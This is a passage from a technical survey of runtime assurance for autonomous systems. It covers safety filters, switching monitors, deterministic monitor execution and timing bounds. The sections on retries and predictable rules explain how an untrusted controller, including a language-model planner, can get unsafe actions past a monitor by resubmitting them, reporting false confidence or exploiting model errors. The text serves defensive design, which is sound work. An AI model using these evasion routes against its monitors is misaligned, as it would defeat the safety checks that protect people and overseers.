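Even with better prediction, these monitors would still make some needless interventions. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that these monitors check whether the recovery manoeuvre is safe, not whether the untrusted controller's own plan is. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is about to come within 10 m of a parked van, and the untrusted controller is about to steer round it. A monitor that simulates one more cycle followed by full braking finds that the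 vehicle would hit the van, so it brakes at once, although the planned swerve was safe.

A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem. It simulates the untrusted controller for longer, tries many start times for the recovery, and accepts the plan if any of them works. Here it would find that the vehicle could swerve for a second or two and then brake safely beside the van. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the untrusted controller run in every state where the one-cycle check does, and possibly in more.

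This freedom weakens the independence that makes runtime assurance attractive. A one-cycle check uses only the next command, while Gatekeeper has to predict a series of commands. Because there may be no safe way to brake halfway through the swerve, either the untrusted controller must behave as the simulation predicted, or the switch must play back the commands that the monitor checked.

### Control barrier function filters

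One way to find the safe command closest to the proposed one is a control barrier function filter, which solves this problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U,

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- x is the current state, and u_des is the command that the untrusted controller proposes.
- u is the command that the filter sends, and U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
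- f(x) + g(x)u is the model's rate of change of the state. The first term is the change with no command, and the second is the effect of the command.
- h is the barrier function, which is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. ∇h is its gradient, so the first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which the designer chooses.

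The constraint allows h to fall, but no faster than α(h). At the edge of the set, where h = 0, h cannot fall at all, so the system cannot leave the set.

For the vehicle, u is the acceleration, and h = d − v²/10 is the distance to spare after full braking at 5 m/s². If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the constraint becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At a speed of 10 m/s, the filter permits the full acceleration of 3 m/s² until the distance falls to 26 m. At 20 m it permits no acceleration, at 15 m it requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m it requires full braking.

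Engineers often call such filters minimally invasive, which is true only relative to the constraint. At 20 m and 10 m/s, one more cycle of full acceleration would leave the vehicle 19 m away with a stopping distance of 10.6 m. A switching monitor would rightly allow that, but the filter forbids it. With α(h) = 5h, the filter would not intervene until about 13 m, but it would then have to brake more abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues also found the filters slightly more conservative than switching in their comparison, because of α. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a design in which a single parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes.

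Finding h is harder. For the vehicle, the obvious choice, h = d, fails because distance changes at the rate −v, which does not contain u, so the filter has nothing to adjust. According to the same 2025 paper, the systematic methods for constructing barrier functions either scale poorly or add conservatism of their own. With several constraints, there may also be no command that satisfies them all. In principle the filter needs no recovery controller if h is known, but Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping one in case the solver finds no answer. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), on a US Air Force programme, adds that the more advanced filters are difficult to write by hand and that the programme's team built a software framework for them.

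Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) compared four filter and switch designs in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. In the simulation, an aggressive controller flew one spacecraft toward another from nearly 10 km away, with a speed limit that fell as it got closer. All four designs kept the approaching spacecraft within the limits. The table gives their average computing times as multiples of the fastest.

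| | Set computed in advance | Simulated recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.00 | 11.31 |
| Barrier function filter | 3.25 | 13.33 |

Simulating the recovery added much more computation than solving the optimisation problem, even though each simulation covered only five seconds. However, the comparison favoured precomputed sets because the thrusters were strong enough to make every permitted state recoverable. The set was therefore easy to write down and excluded no permitted states. Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a precomputed set wherever engineers can define one, but note that defining one becomes difficult as the dynamics and constraints get more complex.

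Chattering, or rapid switching between commands, wears out the actuators, and studies differ on which designs cause it. In the docking simulation, the switch with simulated recovery chattered and the barrier function filters were smooth. Jäger and colleagues (2026) count chattering as a fault of the filters, because small fluctuations in the state near the edge of the set can turn the constraint on and off. The simulated spacecraft followed its model exactly, so the docking result does not show what happens on a vehicle subject to noise.

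### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) fully develops the variant in which the recovery controller is also unverified. The monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe.

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The recovery controller extends this command into a full sequence.
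3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe for ever afterwards, the new sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
4. The switch sends the first command of the stored sequence to the actuators and removes it from the store.

The proof is again by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence, and removing the command just carried out leaves a safe remainder. A recovery controller that crashes or produces nonsense therefore cannot cause an accident, but can only make the monitor reject more commands. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the untrusted controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the recovery controller finds a safe continuation whenever there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

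The tests of Black-Box Simplex used simulated robots and F-16s that had to cross a circle at the same time. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all the robots reached their targets. For the aircraft, the recovery controller was a set of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. Without a monitor, these networks let two of three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both designs were safe. The closest approach was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with the monitor, so the monitored aircraft could fly much closer to their direct routes.

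In a run with fifteen aircraft, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet, which leaves almost no margin for error. The monitor used the same model as the simulated aircraft, so its predictions were exact, but predictions for real aircraft would not be. A stored command sequence is also more vulnerable to error than a recovery controller that measures the state and corrects its course, because the range of possible positions grows as the commands play back. In a test with seven robots, the monitor allowed for sensor noise or disturbances by computing all the positions the robots could reach, which took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds. The robots' equations of motion are linear, and Mehmood and colleagues considered this computation intractable for large nonlinear systems.

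### Coverage

Each of the five rules works only in some conditions. The coverage rule that Nagarajan and colleagues describe for ASTM F3269 therefore allows the untrusted controller to operate only where a capable monitor and a capable recovery function both exist.

A monitor must detect a danger in time and have a manoeuvre that avoids it. If the vehicle's range sensor reaches 40 m, the monitor detects an obstacle too late at 25 m/s, because the vehicle needs 62.5 m to stop even if the brakes work perfectly. On sheet ice, the monitor may detect the obstacle in time but have no way to avoid it. The designer has to exclude both cases, for example by limiting the vehicle to 20 m/s and keeping it off the ice.

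The F-16's ground-collision system does not strictly follow the coverage rule. Hobbs and colleagues list conditions in which it must not act, including landing, aerial refuelling and flight too slow for the recovery manoeuvre. Pilots still fly in these conditions because the controller the system supervises is a trained person. If an unverified autopilot replaced the pilot, the rule would forbid those phases of flight or require another recovery function for them.

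Covering each hazard separately is not enough when hazards can coincide. An aircraft may have one recovery function to avoid the ground and another to stay out of forbidden airspace. One modular design that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most urgent hazard first, so the aircraft might climb away from the ground and into the forbidden airspace. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. With ten hazards, there are 45 pairs to consider.

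### The dispute over learned monitors

The argument for learned monitors is that simple rules cannot detect some hazards. A braking rule uses the distance to an obstacle, but the system must first determine what counts as an obstacle, and no limit on speed or distance can distinguish a child from a plastic bag. He et al. hold that simple thresholds are insufficient for most complex systems with AI components. One of the failures they examined was an insect or dirt on the camera lens. The network's estimate of the aircraft's position may then be wrong but still within the normal range, so a range check would miss the error. On this view, only a detector that has learned from images can recognise an unfamiliar scene or a person in an unusual posture.

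The objection is that a learned monitor brings back the component that nobody could verify. In the two-channel argument, no one can show that pB, the probability that the monitor has a relevant fault, is small. A detector trained on the same kind of images as the controller may also fail on the same inputs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) share this concern about foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that now interpret scenes and plan actions. They would use these models as assistants and have other software check their output wherever correctness has a formal definition. A model could turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and positions, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, while a separate monitor and a verified safe controller enforce the safety rules. But perception errors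 carry over into the list, as they accept, so a verified monitor that relies on it cannot brake for a person the model left out.

Engineers can also confine learning to the design stage. He and colleagues train a statistical model to find the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, then write that boundary into the monitor as explicit limits. The monitor stays simple and does not learn during operation, but its limits are only as good as the runs used to train the model.

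One compromise is to use a learned detector during operation but let it only make the system more cautious. The switch passes the proposed command only if the simple check accepts it and the detector raises no alarm. The original proof still holds whatever the detector does, because the recovery controller is safe from anywhere in the recoverable set, even if it takes over early. This is true only if the recovery action is itself harmless, which sudden braking in heavy traffic may not be, and if the simple check never has to wait for the detector.

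The drawback is more false alarms. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If each one hands over control for 12.45 seconds, as on the delivery robot, the recovery controller will be driving for about an eighth of the time. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the number, but it would delay a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, or 2 m of travel at 10 m/s. It would also remove fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent, because a reflection that fools the detector in one image will probably fool it in the next.

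People may tolerate very few false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16's system, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

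False alarms disrupt the vehicle less when the response is milder. For example, an alarm could make the monitor assume a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², which raises the calculated stopping distance at 10 m/s from 10 m to 16.7 m. The vehicle then keeps a longer distance but does not have to stop for every alarm.

The compromise preserves the existing guarantee but does not extend it. If the detector misses a person that the simple check also cannot recognise, nothing stops the vehicle. Where only a learned detector can recognise people, the coverage rule therefore requires the designer to produce evidence that the detector itself is reliable enough, keep people out of the area, or find a cruder test that needs no recognition, such as stopping for anything solid.

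## Why the same inputs must always give the same verdict

Even a check as simple as d ≥ v²/(2b) can accept a command on one run and reject it on the next, because the surrounding software may deliver the readings in a different order or the monitor may use random numbers. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) defines a deterministic program as one that has exactly one behaviour for a given initial state and inputs. For a monitor, this involves three properties, some of which may hold without the others: the code gives the same output for the same inputs, the software handles messages in the same order, and the rule for admitting commands does not use randomness.

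### What testing and proof lose

If a monitor can produce different outputs from the same readings and stored memory, a passed test shows only that it was right once. Testing all 4.3 billion inputs of the braking check is conclusive only because the check always gives the same output for the same input. A proof about the formula also doesn't apply to a monitor whose outputs vary, because its program does not always compute the formula.

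Code that passes this test can still depend on the order of its messages. Suppose the vehicle travels at a steady 10 m/s, so it needs 10 m to stop, and the monitor checks the latest distance reading every tenth of a second. The last reading was 10.5 m and the next is 9.5 m. If the new reading arrives just before the check, the monitor triggers. If it arrives just after, the monitor accepts the old reading, and the vehicle travels another metre before the next check.

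Faults that depend on message timing are hard to reproduce. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that normally uses the third camera image but uses the second when the object detector runs slightly late. If the older image causes a fault, it may not recur when an engineer repeats the test. A proof has to cover every possible order, and six messages can arrive in 720 orders in a single cycle. Designers can sometimes avoid checking every order by assuming that every reading is one cycle old, which at 10 m/s means the monitor triggers a metre earlier.

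The admission rule may also involve chance. A monitor might simulate a few hundred random disturbances and accept a command if nearly all the runs end safely. Tests can then only estimate its error rate, and the induction gives only a probability of staying safe. A monitor that rejects commands with a calculated collision probability above 1% is still deterministic if it always calculates the same probability from the same readings.

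### Where the variation comes from

Thread scheduling is a common source of nondeterminism. Menard and colleagues show a program that sets a number on a server, adds to it and reads it back. A programmer would expect it to print 3, but it can print any of four results. The result varies because the server gives each request its own thread and the operating system decides which thread goes first, even though the server never runs two requests at once.

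Messages between programs are a second source of nondeterminism. Many robots use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), in which programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to them. According to *Maxwait* (2026), a program that subscribes to several topics receives their messages in no defined order. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on driving software in which a car could process a command to reverse before the command to stop, and so try to reverse at high speed.

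*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a runtime assurance framework built on an earlier version of ROS. Its delivery robots have monitors for collisions, forbidden areas and low battery, and a fixed priority determines which recovery action runs when several monitors are triggered. This priority does not control how recent each robot's position data is when the monitor checks it, because the parts exchange messages asynchronously.

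Arithmetic can also vary with the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, which keeps only about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. If several processor cores each add up part of a list, and the program combines their results in whatever order they finish, the total can change from run to run. The difference is usually tiny and matters only near the trigger threshold. A small margin there protects the vehicle, but two copies of a monitor can still disagree about the same reading.

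Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to control, because a fixed seed makes a program draw the same sequence of numbers on every run. This makes tests repeatable, but if the monitor gives the wrong verdict on an input, it will give that same wrong verdict every time.

### The brake assistant and newer measurements

Menard and colleagues measured how message timing affects a demonstration brake assistant from AUTOSAR, a consortium that sets software standards for cars. The assistant, which is not intended for use on the road, follows the consortium's Adaptive Platform standard for demanding applications such as automated driving.

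The braking system has five components in a chain. The first sends a camera image about every 50 ms, and the second receives it. The third finds the lane, the fourth looks for vehicles in that lane, and the fifth decides whether to brake. Each component wakes every 50 ms and reads an input buffer that holds only one item, so an item is lost if a new one arrives before the component reads it. The fourth component needs both the image and the lane position, so it can also combine an image with the lane position from a different image.

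The team ran the assistant on 100,000 images and repeated the experiment 20 times. The share of lost or mismatched inputs ranged from 0.018% to 22.25% and averaged 5.60%. The main cause seems to have been the components' start times, which are difficult to control. A team that tested the assistant only once might have seen the 0.018% and concluded that it worked.

To fix this, Menard and colleagues attached a time tag to every message. Let t be the tag, D the deadline by which the sender must have sent the message, L the longest network delay and E the largest difference between the two computers' clocks. The receiver waits until t + D + L + E, when no message with an earlier tag can still arrive, and then handles messages in the order of their tags. The vehicle-detection component should receive an image and a lane position with the same tag, and it treats a missing one as an error.

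They report that the new version ran correctly and deterministically on the same computers. It adds delay, because every component has to allow for the slowest case. The components have deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 ms, and each message between them is allowed 5 ms, so a braking decision can come up to 75 ms after the image arrives. These deadlines were estimates, and the result depends on their accuracy. But if a component misses its deadline, the software detects an error instead of silently losing an image.

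The Adaptive Platform's own feature for this purpose, the deterministic client, worked only within a single component and did not control the messages between components. According to *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026), later releases of the standard dropped it.

Teper and colleagues found similar variation in ROS 2. Their benchmark imitates the structure of a self-driving system, with 24 programs that do a fixed amount of arithmetic instead of real driving. They ran it 20 times under ordinary ROS 2 and 20 times under Lingua Franca, a language that also orders events by time tags. For each pair of the planner's six inputs, they recorded which one the planner processed first.

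| 20 runs of 60 seconds each | Ordinary ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Input pairs whose order shifted by over 10 percentage points between runs | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average delay from sensor to command in each run, after startup | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Longest delay after startup | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest delay including startup | 1,455.1 ms | 102.1 ms |

Deterministic execution made the average delay longer but left the longest delay after startup almost unchanged. A monitor's trigger threshold has to allow for the longest delay, so the longer average matters little. The method does not work for every program. For example, if two programs publish on the same topic, their messages can still arrive in either order.

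Huang and colleagues prove, for a similar scheme, that if every component reads its inputs and writes its outputs at times fixed in advance, the behaviour of the whole application depends on neither the scheduling nor the computer. Engineers can therefore test the application on a different machine from the one in the vehicle. The theorem assumes that each component's code is deterministic. In a vehicle, every computation must also finish before its output is due.

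### Monitors written as equations

Designers can also avoid much of this variation by writing the monitor in a stream-based language. They define the monitor as a set of equations over sequences of readings, and a tool turns the equations into a program. The following example, written in the language RTLola, simplifies a drone monitor from *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025).

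```
input distance: Float
output closer: Bool := distance.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: distance) >= distance
trigger closer && distance < 10.0 "Too close"
```

The first line declares the distance readings. The second compares the current reading with the previous one, or with itself if there is no previous reading. The third raises an alarm if the obstacle is getting closer and is less than 10 m away.

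| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance (m) | 12 | 11 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| closer | true | true | true | true | false |
| Alarm | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Before the monitor runs, RTLola builds a graph of which equations use which values. Here `closer` depends on `distance`, and the alarm depends on both, so they can be evaluated in only one order. The graph also shows how much memory the monitor needs. The specification uses the previous value of `distance` and no other past value, so the monitor has to store only that one value, however long it runs.

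Some specifications do not determine a unique output. The equations s = t + 1 and t = s have no solution, while s = t and t = s have infinitely many. RTLola rejects both pairs because each value depends on the other within the same step. It allows a running total because the total depends on itself only through its previous value.

Copilot, which NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, accepts only specifications that need a limited number of past values, and it generates C code that stores those values in fixed-length arrays. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generated code contains no loops or recursion.

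R2U2 handles requirements that depend on later readings. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) reports that it has run on aircraft, spacecraft and robots. If a signal must be true for two steps in a row and is true at step 0, the verdict on step 0 has to wait until step 1. *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) therefore pairs two observers for each such requirement. One gives the final verdict as soon as the readings settle it, within a time known in advance, and the other outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step. A switch that uses these outputs needs a fixed rule for "maybe", and the cautious choice is to treat it as a rejection.

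### What has been proved about the generated code

A clear specification helps only if the generated program matches it. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which checks this for each program Copilot generates. It proves that the specification and the C program start in matching states, and that each step keeps them matching and raises the same alarms. By induction, they match at every step. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, the tool proved 44 conditions. Ten concern the stored values, thirty rule out reads and writes outside the program's array, and four concern the alarms.

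The work exposed several bugs in Copilot. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the specification language defines it as 0. Others could have made the program access memory incorrectly.

The proof still relies on the C compiler and on the tool's model of the compiled code. It also assumes that user-written functions that respond to an alarm do not alter the monitor's memory. By default, the tool checks only that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order, and does not analyse rounding. Scott and colleagues therefore avoid a compiler option that allows reordering. Randomised tests and measurements, not this proof, provided the evidence that time and memory use were bounded for monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center.

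The 2020 compiler described in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* does something similar for Lola, the language from which RTLola developed. For every benchmark, it either produced a verified monitor or found an error in the specification. Proof times varied greatly, even between runs on the same monitor, but this does no harm because the proof is finished before the monitor is used.

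These proofs do not show that the specification is right. In the example above, the alarm sounds at step 3 although the distance has not changed, because the second line uses "greater than or equal to".

### Why retries defeat a statistical check

Errors in the admission rule become much more serious if the untrusted controller can try again. Planners that use language models or random sampling often propose many actions and carry out the first one the monitor accepts. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that applies a statistical test to each proposal and wrongly admits any given bad action with probability 0.05. If all the proposals are bad and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k proposals gets through is

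1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

This is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The controller does not have to be malicious, only persistent.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If the test errs on either all the bad actions or none of them, the probability stays at 0.05 however often the controller tries. At the other extreme, if no two errors occur together, it reaches 0.5 after 10 tries and 1 after 20.

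The test in this example uses no random numbers, but each proposal depends on a different noisy measurement, and a controller that tries enough proposals will find one where the noise hides the danger. Repeatable code is therefore not enough. A monitor that runs a fresh random simulation for each proposal is weaker still, because the controller could get the same bad action approved by resubmitting it.

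### Soundness of the whole admitted set

According to Wan and colleagues, the monitor must instead guarantee that its admitted set, which contains every action it would accept in the current cycle, is sound. The set is sound if every action in it is viable, meaning that the action keeps the system in the recoverable set. Their theorem states that the highest probability with which any controller could get a non-viable action carried out equals the probability that the admitted set is unsound.

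The proof is that a bad action can be carried out only if it is in the admitted set, and if the set contains one, some controller will choose it. In the example with 50 bad actions, the probability that the set contains at least one of them is 0.92 before the controller has tried anything.

The monitor can meet this requirement by working with a set of possible states.

1. The state estimator supplies a set C of states the system might be in. Let Γ be the probability that the true state is ever outside C during the mission.
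2. The monitor admits only actions that are viable for every state in C.
3. If the true state is in C, every admitted action is therefore viable, and it does not matter which one the controller chooses or how often it tries.

Two other things can go wrong. In cycle t, the calculation in step 2 may admit an action that it should not, with probability εₜ. The design-time certificate, which is the argument that viable actions and the recovery controller really do keep the system safe, may also fail, with probability η. Adding these up gives

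P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η.

If the calculation in step 2 relies on random sampling, εₜ is above zero and adds up over time. At ten cycles a second, an error probability of one in a million per cycle adds 0.036 to the bound every hour. If step 2 is a deterministic check that the designers have proved correct, every εₜ is zero and the bound is Γ + η. The remaining risk then lies in the state estimate and the design-time certificate.

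For example, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the estimator places the obstacle between 11 and 13 m away. If the distance is 13 m, the vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second and still stop in time. If it is 11 m, any acceleration would leave too little room to stop. The monitor therefore admits only steady speed or braking. However often the controller proposes acceleration, the monitor will reject it until the estimate changes. The drawback is that the monitor blocks acceleration even when the obstacle is really 13 m away. Wan and colleagues prove that no admission rule can fully avoid this trade-off when the sensors cannot distinguish two such states.

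### Whether a predictable rule can be exploited

One objection is that a deterministic rule is predictable, so a controller, or an attacker who has taken it over, could submit many commands and learn exactly which ones the monitor accepts.

The theorem already covers controllers that know the true state, all the sensor noise so far and the entire admitted set, which is more than probing could reveal. An attacker who maps a sound set learns only which actions are safe. Adding randomness offers little protection if the set is unsound, because repeated attempts quickly overcome it, as the retry calculation shows.

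This answer depends on the theorem's conditions. The controller must have no other route to the actuators and no way to loosen the check through the information it supplies. The monitor can safely use the controller's suggestions to narrow the admitted set. But if it skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, an attacker can bypass the check by reporting high confidence.

Γ and η must also hold for every possible controller, including one that finds the monitor's errors by probing it. If the designers overestimated how well the brakes work on a certain kind of surface, a controller trained alongside the monitor might learn to drive fast on it, and a deterministic monitor would wrongly allow this every time. But engineers could at least reproduce the failure and correct the model.

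A controller could also steer the vehicle into conditions where the sensors perform badly, for example by driving towards a low sun. Wan and colleagues therefore warn that an error rate measured under one controller does not automatically apply to others. Estimates based on fixed limits for sensor noise remain valid across controllers as long as the noise stays within those limits.

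## How fast the monitor must act and how that is proved

Even a monitor that never lets an unsafe command through cannot prevent a crash if the recovery command reaches the brakes too late. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on each delay along the way and a trigger threshold that makes the monitor act early enough to allow for the total delay.

### The chain of delays

The 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, the aviation standard on runtime assurance, named the parts of this total. The names still appear in the marked-up version of its successor, *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). Input delay covers the sensors and the input manager. Decision delay covers the monitor and the switch. Recovery delay is the time the recovery controller takes to begin changing the aircraft's motion. These three delays add up to the response time. The recovery time is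 the response time plus the time for the manoeuvre itself and, if a person has to act, that person's reaction time.

For the vehicle from the earlier sections, a response time of 0.2 s might break down as follows, using illustrative values.

| Step | Longest time (ms) | Term in the 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next sensor reading | 50 | None |
| Sensor produces the reading | 40 | Input delay |
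| Input manager and state estimation | 20 | Input delay |
| Monitor decides | 10 | Decision delay |
| Switch changes over | 10 | Decision delay |
| Brakes begin to act | 70 | Recovery delay |
| Total | 200 | |

The first row has no name because the 2017 edition measures time from the inputs to the runtime assurance system. An obstacle that appears just after one reading goes unnoticed until the next, so the designer must add the whole interval between readings.

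The 2017 edition also expected manufacturers to calculate the delays separately for each recovery function. A drone that can either turn back or open a parachute would therefore have two trigger thresholds. The 2021 edition instead has a section on event sequencing and timing, and an appendix with an example latency requirement.

### The trigger distance

Let τ be the response time, a the maximum acceleration the untrusted controller can command, and b the guaranteed braking deceleration. Suppose the vehicle passes the check at speed v, and the untrusted controller then commands acceleration a until the brakes act.

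1. During the delay, the vehicle covers vτ + ½aτ² metres.
2. Its speed rises to v + aτ.
3. Braking from that speed takes (v + aτ)²/(2b) metres.

The monitor must therefore trigger at the distance

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

With v = 10 m/s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², this gives a stopping distance of 10 m with no delay, 13.3 m with a delay of 0.2 s and 16.8 m with 0.4 s. The first 0.2 s of delay adds 3.3 m. The vehicle covers about 2.1 m of that before the brakes act, and it needs the other 1.2 m because it then brakes from 10.6 m/s instead of 10 m/s. With this 0.2 s delay, braking takes another 2.1 s, so the recovery time is about 2.3 s.

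Around this point, each additional 10 ms of delay adds about 17 cm. Halving the monitor's decision time would remove only 8 cm, while halving the delay in the brakes would remove 59 cm. Speeding up the monitor therefore often helps less than speeding up an actuator or sensor.

Delay also lowers the vehicle's maximum allowed speed. With a sensor range of 40 m, a delay of 0.2 s reduces that speed from 20 m/s to about 18.4 m/s. If recovery depends on a person who needs another second to react, the trigger distance at 10 m/s rises to 32.7 m. Errors in measured distance and speed require a further margin.

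Machine builders use a similar calculation to decide how far a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them, must stand from the moving parts. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such safeguards, gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C.

K is the approach speed of a person or hand, T is the time from interrupting the beam to the end of the dangerous movement, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it is detected. T includes the machine's stopping time, so it corresponds to the recovery time in ASTM F3269, not the response time.

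Suppose a curtain detects objects 30 mm wide and the machine stops within 0.3 s. For this type of curtain, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The first calculation uses K = 2,000 mm/s and gives a distance of 728 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the standard permits K = 1,600 mm/s, which reduces the distance to 608 mm. Each additional 0.1 s of stopping time then adds 160 mm. A 2024 revision keeps the product K × T but splits the added distance into separate terms.

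### Proofs that give a required sensor rate

Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and calculate how often the monitor has to check. Slagel, White and colleagues did this at NASA in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They assume only that the untrusted controller's acceleration is limited. The monitor checks a condition M at least once every δ seconds. A second condition, G, describes states from which the recovery controller can take over.

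1. The system starts in a safe state where M or G holds.
2. Whatever the untrusted controller does, the system remains safe until the next check, and if M has failed by then, G holds.
3. From every state in G, the recovery controller keeps the system safe.

The second part fails if δ is too long, so this part determines the sensor rate. In Slagel and colleagues' example, a vehicle starts from rest at a distance L from a line it must not cross, and it can accelerate and brake equally hard, at A. At full acceleration, it reaches the halfway point after √(L/A) seconds and must start braking there. The interval between checks can therefore be no longer than √(L/A), a requirement they discovered while working on the proof.

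With L = 100 m and A = 1 m/s², the longest interval between checks is 10 s. A monitor that checks this rarely has to take over at the first check after the vehicle sets off. More frequent checks let it wait longer. The switching position is 40.5 m with one check per second and 49 m with ten. The theoretical maximum is 50 m, so checking even faster gains at most about 1 m. The example uses A = 1 because the published formula for the switching position has consistent units only at that value.

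A companion paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, applies the method to three drone operations. In one, two drones approach each other head-on at up to V, and the supervised one moves sideways to stay at least D away from the other. The sideways move takes √(2D/A) seconds, so the monitor must act while the gap is still larger than

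D + 2V(δ + √(2D/A)).

With D = 10 m, V = 10 m/s and A = 5 m/s², this is 50 m if the monitor checks continuously and 54 m if it checks every 0.2 s. The proof requires δ to be less than √(2D/A), which is 2 s here.

Another example keeps an aircraft inside a circular airspace. The recovery controller turns the aircraft towards the centre and then flies straight. The untrusted controller may fly only in an inner circle, and the ring around it must be at least as wide as the distance flown in δ seconds plus twice the turning radius. Slagel and colleagues calculate in advance how long the turn will last, because a recovery controller that waited for a reading showing the aircraft facing the centre could miss that moment between two readings.

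The remaining example, a drone following another, needs more caution. The two speeds can differ by at most ΔV, the follower brakes at A, and the drones must stay D apart. The proof is said to require δ ≤ ΔV/A. But the switching condition as printed simplifies to a gap of

D + (ΔV² − A²δ²)/(2A),

which shrinks as the checks become rarer. This cannot be right. A follower that closes in at ΔV for δ seconds before it brakes needs D + ΔV·δ + ΔV²/(2A). With ΔV = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and δ = 0.2 s, that is D + 12 m, whereas the printed condition gives D + 9.9 m. The stated limit on δ is exactly the value at which the printed gap falls to D, so it may result from the same slip. A theorem prover checks the formulas in the proof file, and somebody still has to compare them with the printed formulas and the monitor's code.

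All these models assume that the switch and the recovery controller act immediately after a failed check. In a real vehicle, δ has to cover the other delays too.

### Bounding the running time of one program

The monitor's 10 ms in the delay chain must be an upper limit, called its worst-case execution time. Engineers can estimate it by measurement or static analysis.

Engineers can estimate a program's worst-case running time by running it many times on the real hardware and recording the longest time. That time can't exceed the true worst case, but it may be shorter, because the slowest combination of inputs and processor state may never occur in the tests. In static analysis, a tool examines the compiled program. It finds all the possible paths, takes the largest number of times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to calculate how long the slowest path takes. If the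 model is right, the result is at least as long as the true worst case, but it may be much longer.

Suppose a monitor checks up to 16 obstacles and spends 30 microseconds on each distant one and 80 on each near one. Static analysis would give a worst-case bound of 16 × 80 = 1,280 microseconds. If a test drive never met more than three distant and two near obstacles at once, the longest measured time would be 250 microseconds, about a fifth of the bound.

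Jäger and colleagues found that the slowest of the monitor's 81,749 decisions on their delivery robot took nearly 150 times as long as the average. They do not explain the difference, but they call for a formal timing analysis.

At 20 decisions per second, those 81,749 decisions are only 68 minutes of driving. Even if all of them finished on time and were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of late decisions would be about one in 27,000, or 2.6 an hour. Measurements like these show that a design is practical, but they are weak evidence that it will meet its time limit on every cycle.

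Static analysis needs an accurate model of the processor, which is feasible for a simple microcontroller. The analysis is harder on a processor with several cores, because other programs can slow the monitor by competing for memory, and the analysis has to account for that.

### Several programs on one processor

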